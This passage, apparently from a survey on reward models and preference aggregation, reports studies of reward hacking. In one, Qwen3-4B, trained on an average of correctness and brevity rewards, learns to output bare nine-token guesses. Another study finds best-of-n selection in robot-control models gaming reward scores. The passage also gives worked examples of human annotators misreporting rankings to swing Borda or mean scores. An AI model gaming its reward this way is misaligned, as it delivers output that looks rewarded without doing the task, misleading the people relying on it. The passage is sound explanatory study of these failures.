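The penalty greatly reduced the decline at large n. On the two harder tests, ignoring the reward and choosing the most familiar response worked best, which suggests that the reward model made selection worse there. Some of the gain may come from formatting. In one example from Yu and colleagues, the response that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was wrong and also ignored the required answer format, which made it look unfamiliar.

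This penalty depends on how unusual a response is rather than how harmful, so it would barely lower the score of a dangerous answer in a familiar style and could greatly lower that of an original, correct answer. The tests used only right and wrong answers, so they don't measure protection against rare severe harm.

Developers can also select candidates at random, with higher probabilities for higher scores. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests this on models that control robots, with separate scores for safety and task completion. At n = 75, a moderate amount of randomness gave better results than always taking the top score. No single setting was best for both safety and task success under every type of error, and the paper calls the benefit modest.

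### Accurate rewards that are easy to earn

Combining rewards can fail even when each reward measures what it should. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for using fewer than 200 tokens. They measured pass@4, the share of problems for which at least one of four attempts is correct.

| Training reward | Pass@4 | Average length in tokens | Both correct and short |
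|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 11.8% |
| Average of the two | 0.220 | 9 | 20.7% |
| 90% correctness, 10% brevity | 0.213 | 9 | 20.0% |
| Lower of the two | 0.219 | 9 | 20.5% |
| Brevity counts only if correct | 0.581 | 175 | 33.2% |

When trained on the average of the correctness and brevity rewards, the model learned to write a bare guess of about nine tokens, which always earned the brevity reward. Taking the lower of the two rewards gives a long correct solution nothing. Guesses were both short and correct about a fifth of the time, more often than the worked solutions of the model trained only on correctness were. The rule in the last row gives 0 for any wrong answer, 0.5 for a long correct one and 1 for a short correct one, so a wrong answer gains nothing by being short.

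Ranking by win probability would not have fixed the problem with the average, because it gives the same order as mean reward when rewards are yes-or-no, just as it does when answers are right or wrong. Standardising each reward separately didn't help either (pass@4 of 0.217), nor did a Lagrangian method, which adjusts the weights during training to enforce a constraint (0.222).

These results concern training, whereas best-of-n can return only what the reference policy already writes, so it can't teach a model to guess. The conditional rule also requires one reward to take priority. Li and colleagues train briefly on each reward alone and choose the one that changes the language model least per token. They ended up with correctness in every setting they tested, but they acknowledge that a small change doesn't guarantee that a reward reflects what people want.

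### Annotators who misreport

Errors can also be deliberate, as when annotators under Borda scoring lie about their favourite's strongest rival. Suppose that 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, D from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, A, D. If everyone is honest, A wins. If B's supporters pretend to rank A last, B wins:

| Response | Win probability, honest | Win probability, A ranked last by B's supporters |
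|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| D | 0 | 0.2 |

B's supporters lie only by claiming to prefer D to A, which takes some wins away from A. More than 20% of all annotators must do this to change the winner. The false comparisons are identical to the honest ones in the earlier example with A, B and D, so a developer can't detect the lie from win probabilities alone. If A's supporters respond by ranking B last, A wins again with 0.6, and D, everyone's true last choice, moves ahead of B by 0.5 to 0.4.

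Exaggerated ratings do the same to means. Suppose the annotators rate A and B from 0 to 10. The larger group honestly gives A an 8 and B a 6, and the smaller group honestly gives A a 6 and B an 8, so A leads by 7.2 to 6.8. If everyone in the smaller group instead gives A a 0 and B a 10, B leads by 7.6 to 4.8. B would lead even if just over 5% of all annotators exaggerated this way, and on a scale without limits, one annotator could put B ahead.

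Both tactics require annotators to know which response is the main rival, and this is harder when each person sees only a few randomly chosen pairs. When responses are selected by their lowest rating, a single annotator can block any response by giving it a 0, without knowing which one is the main rival.
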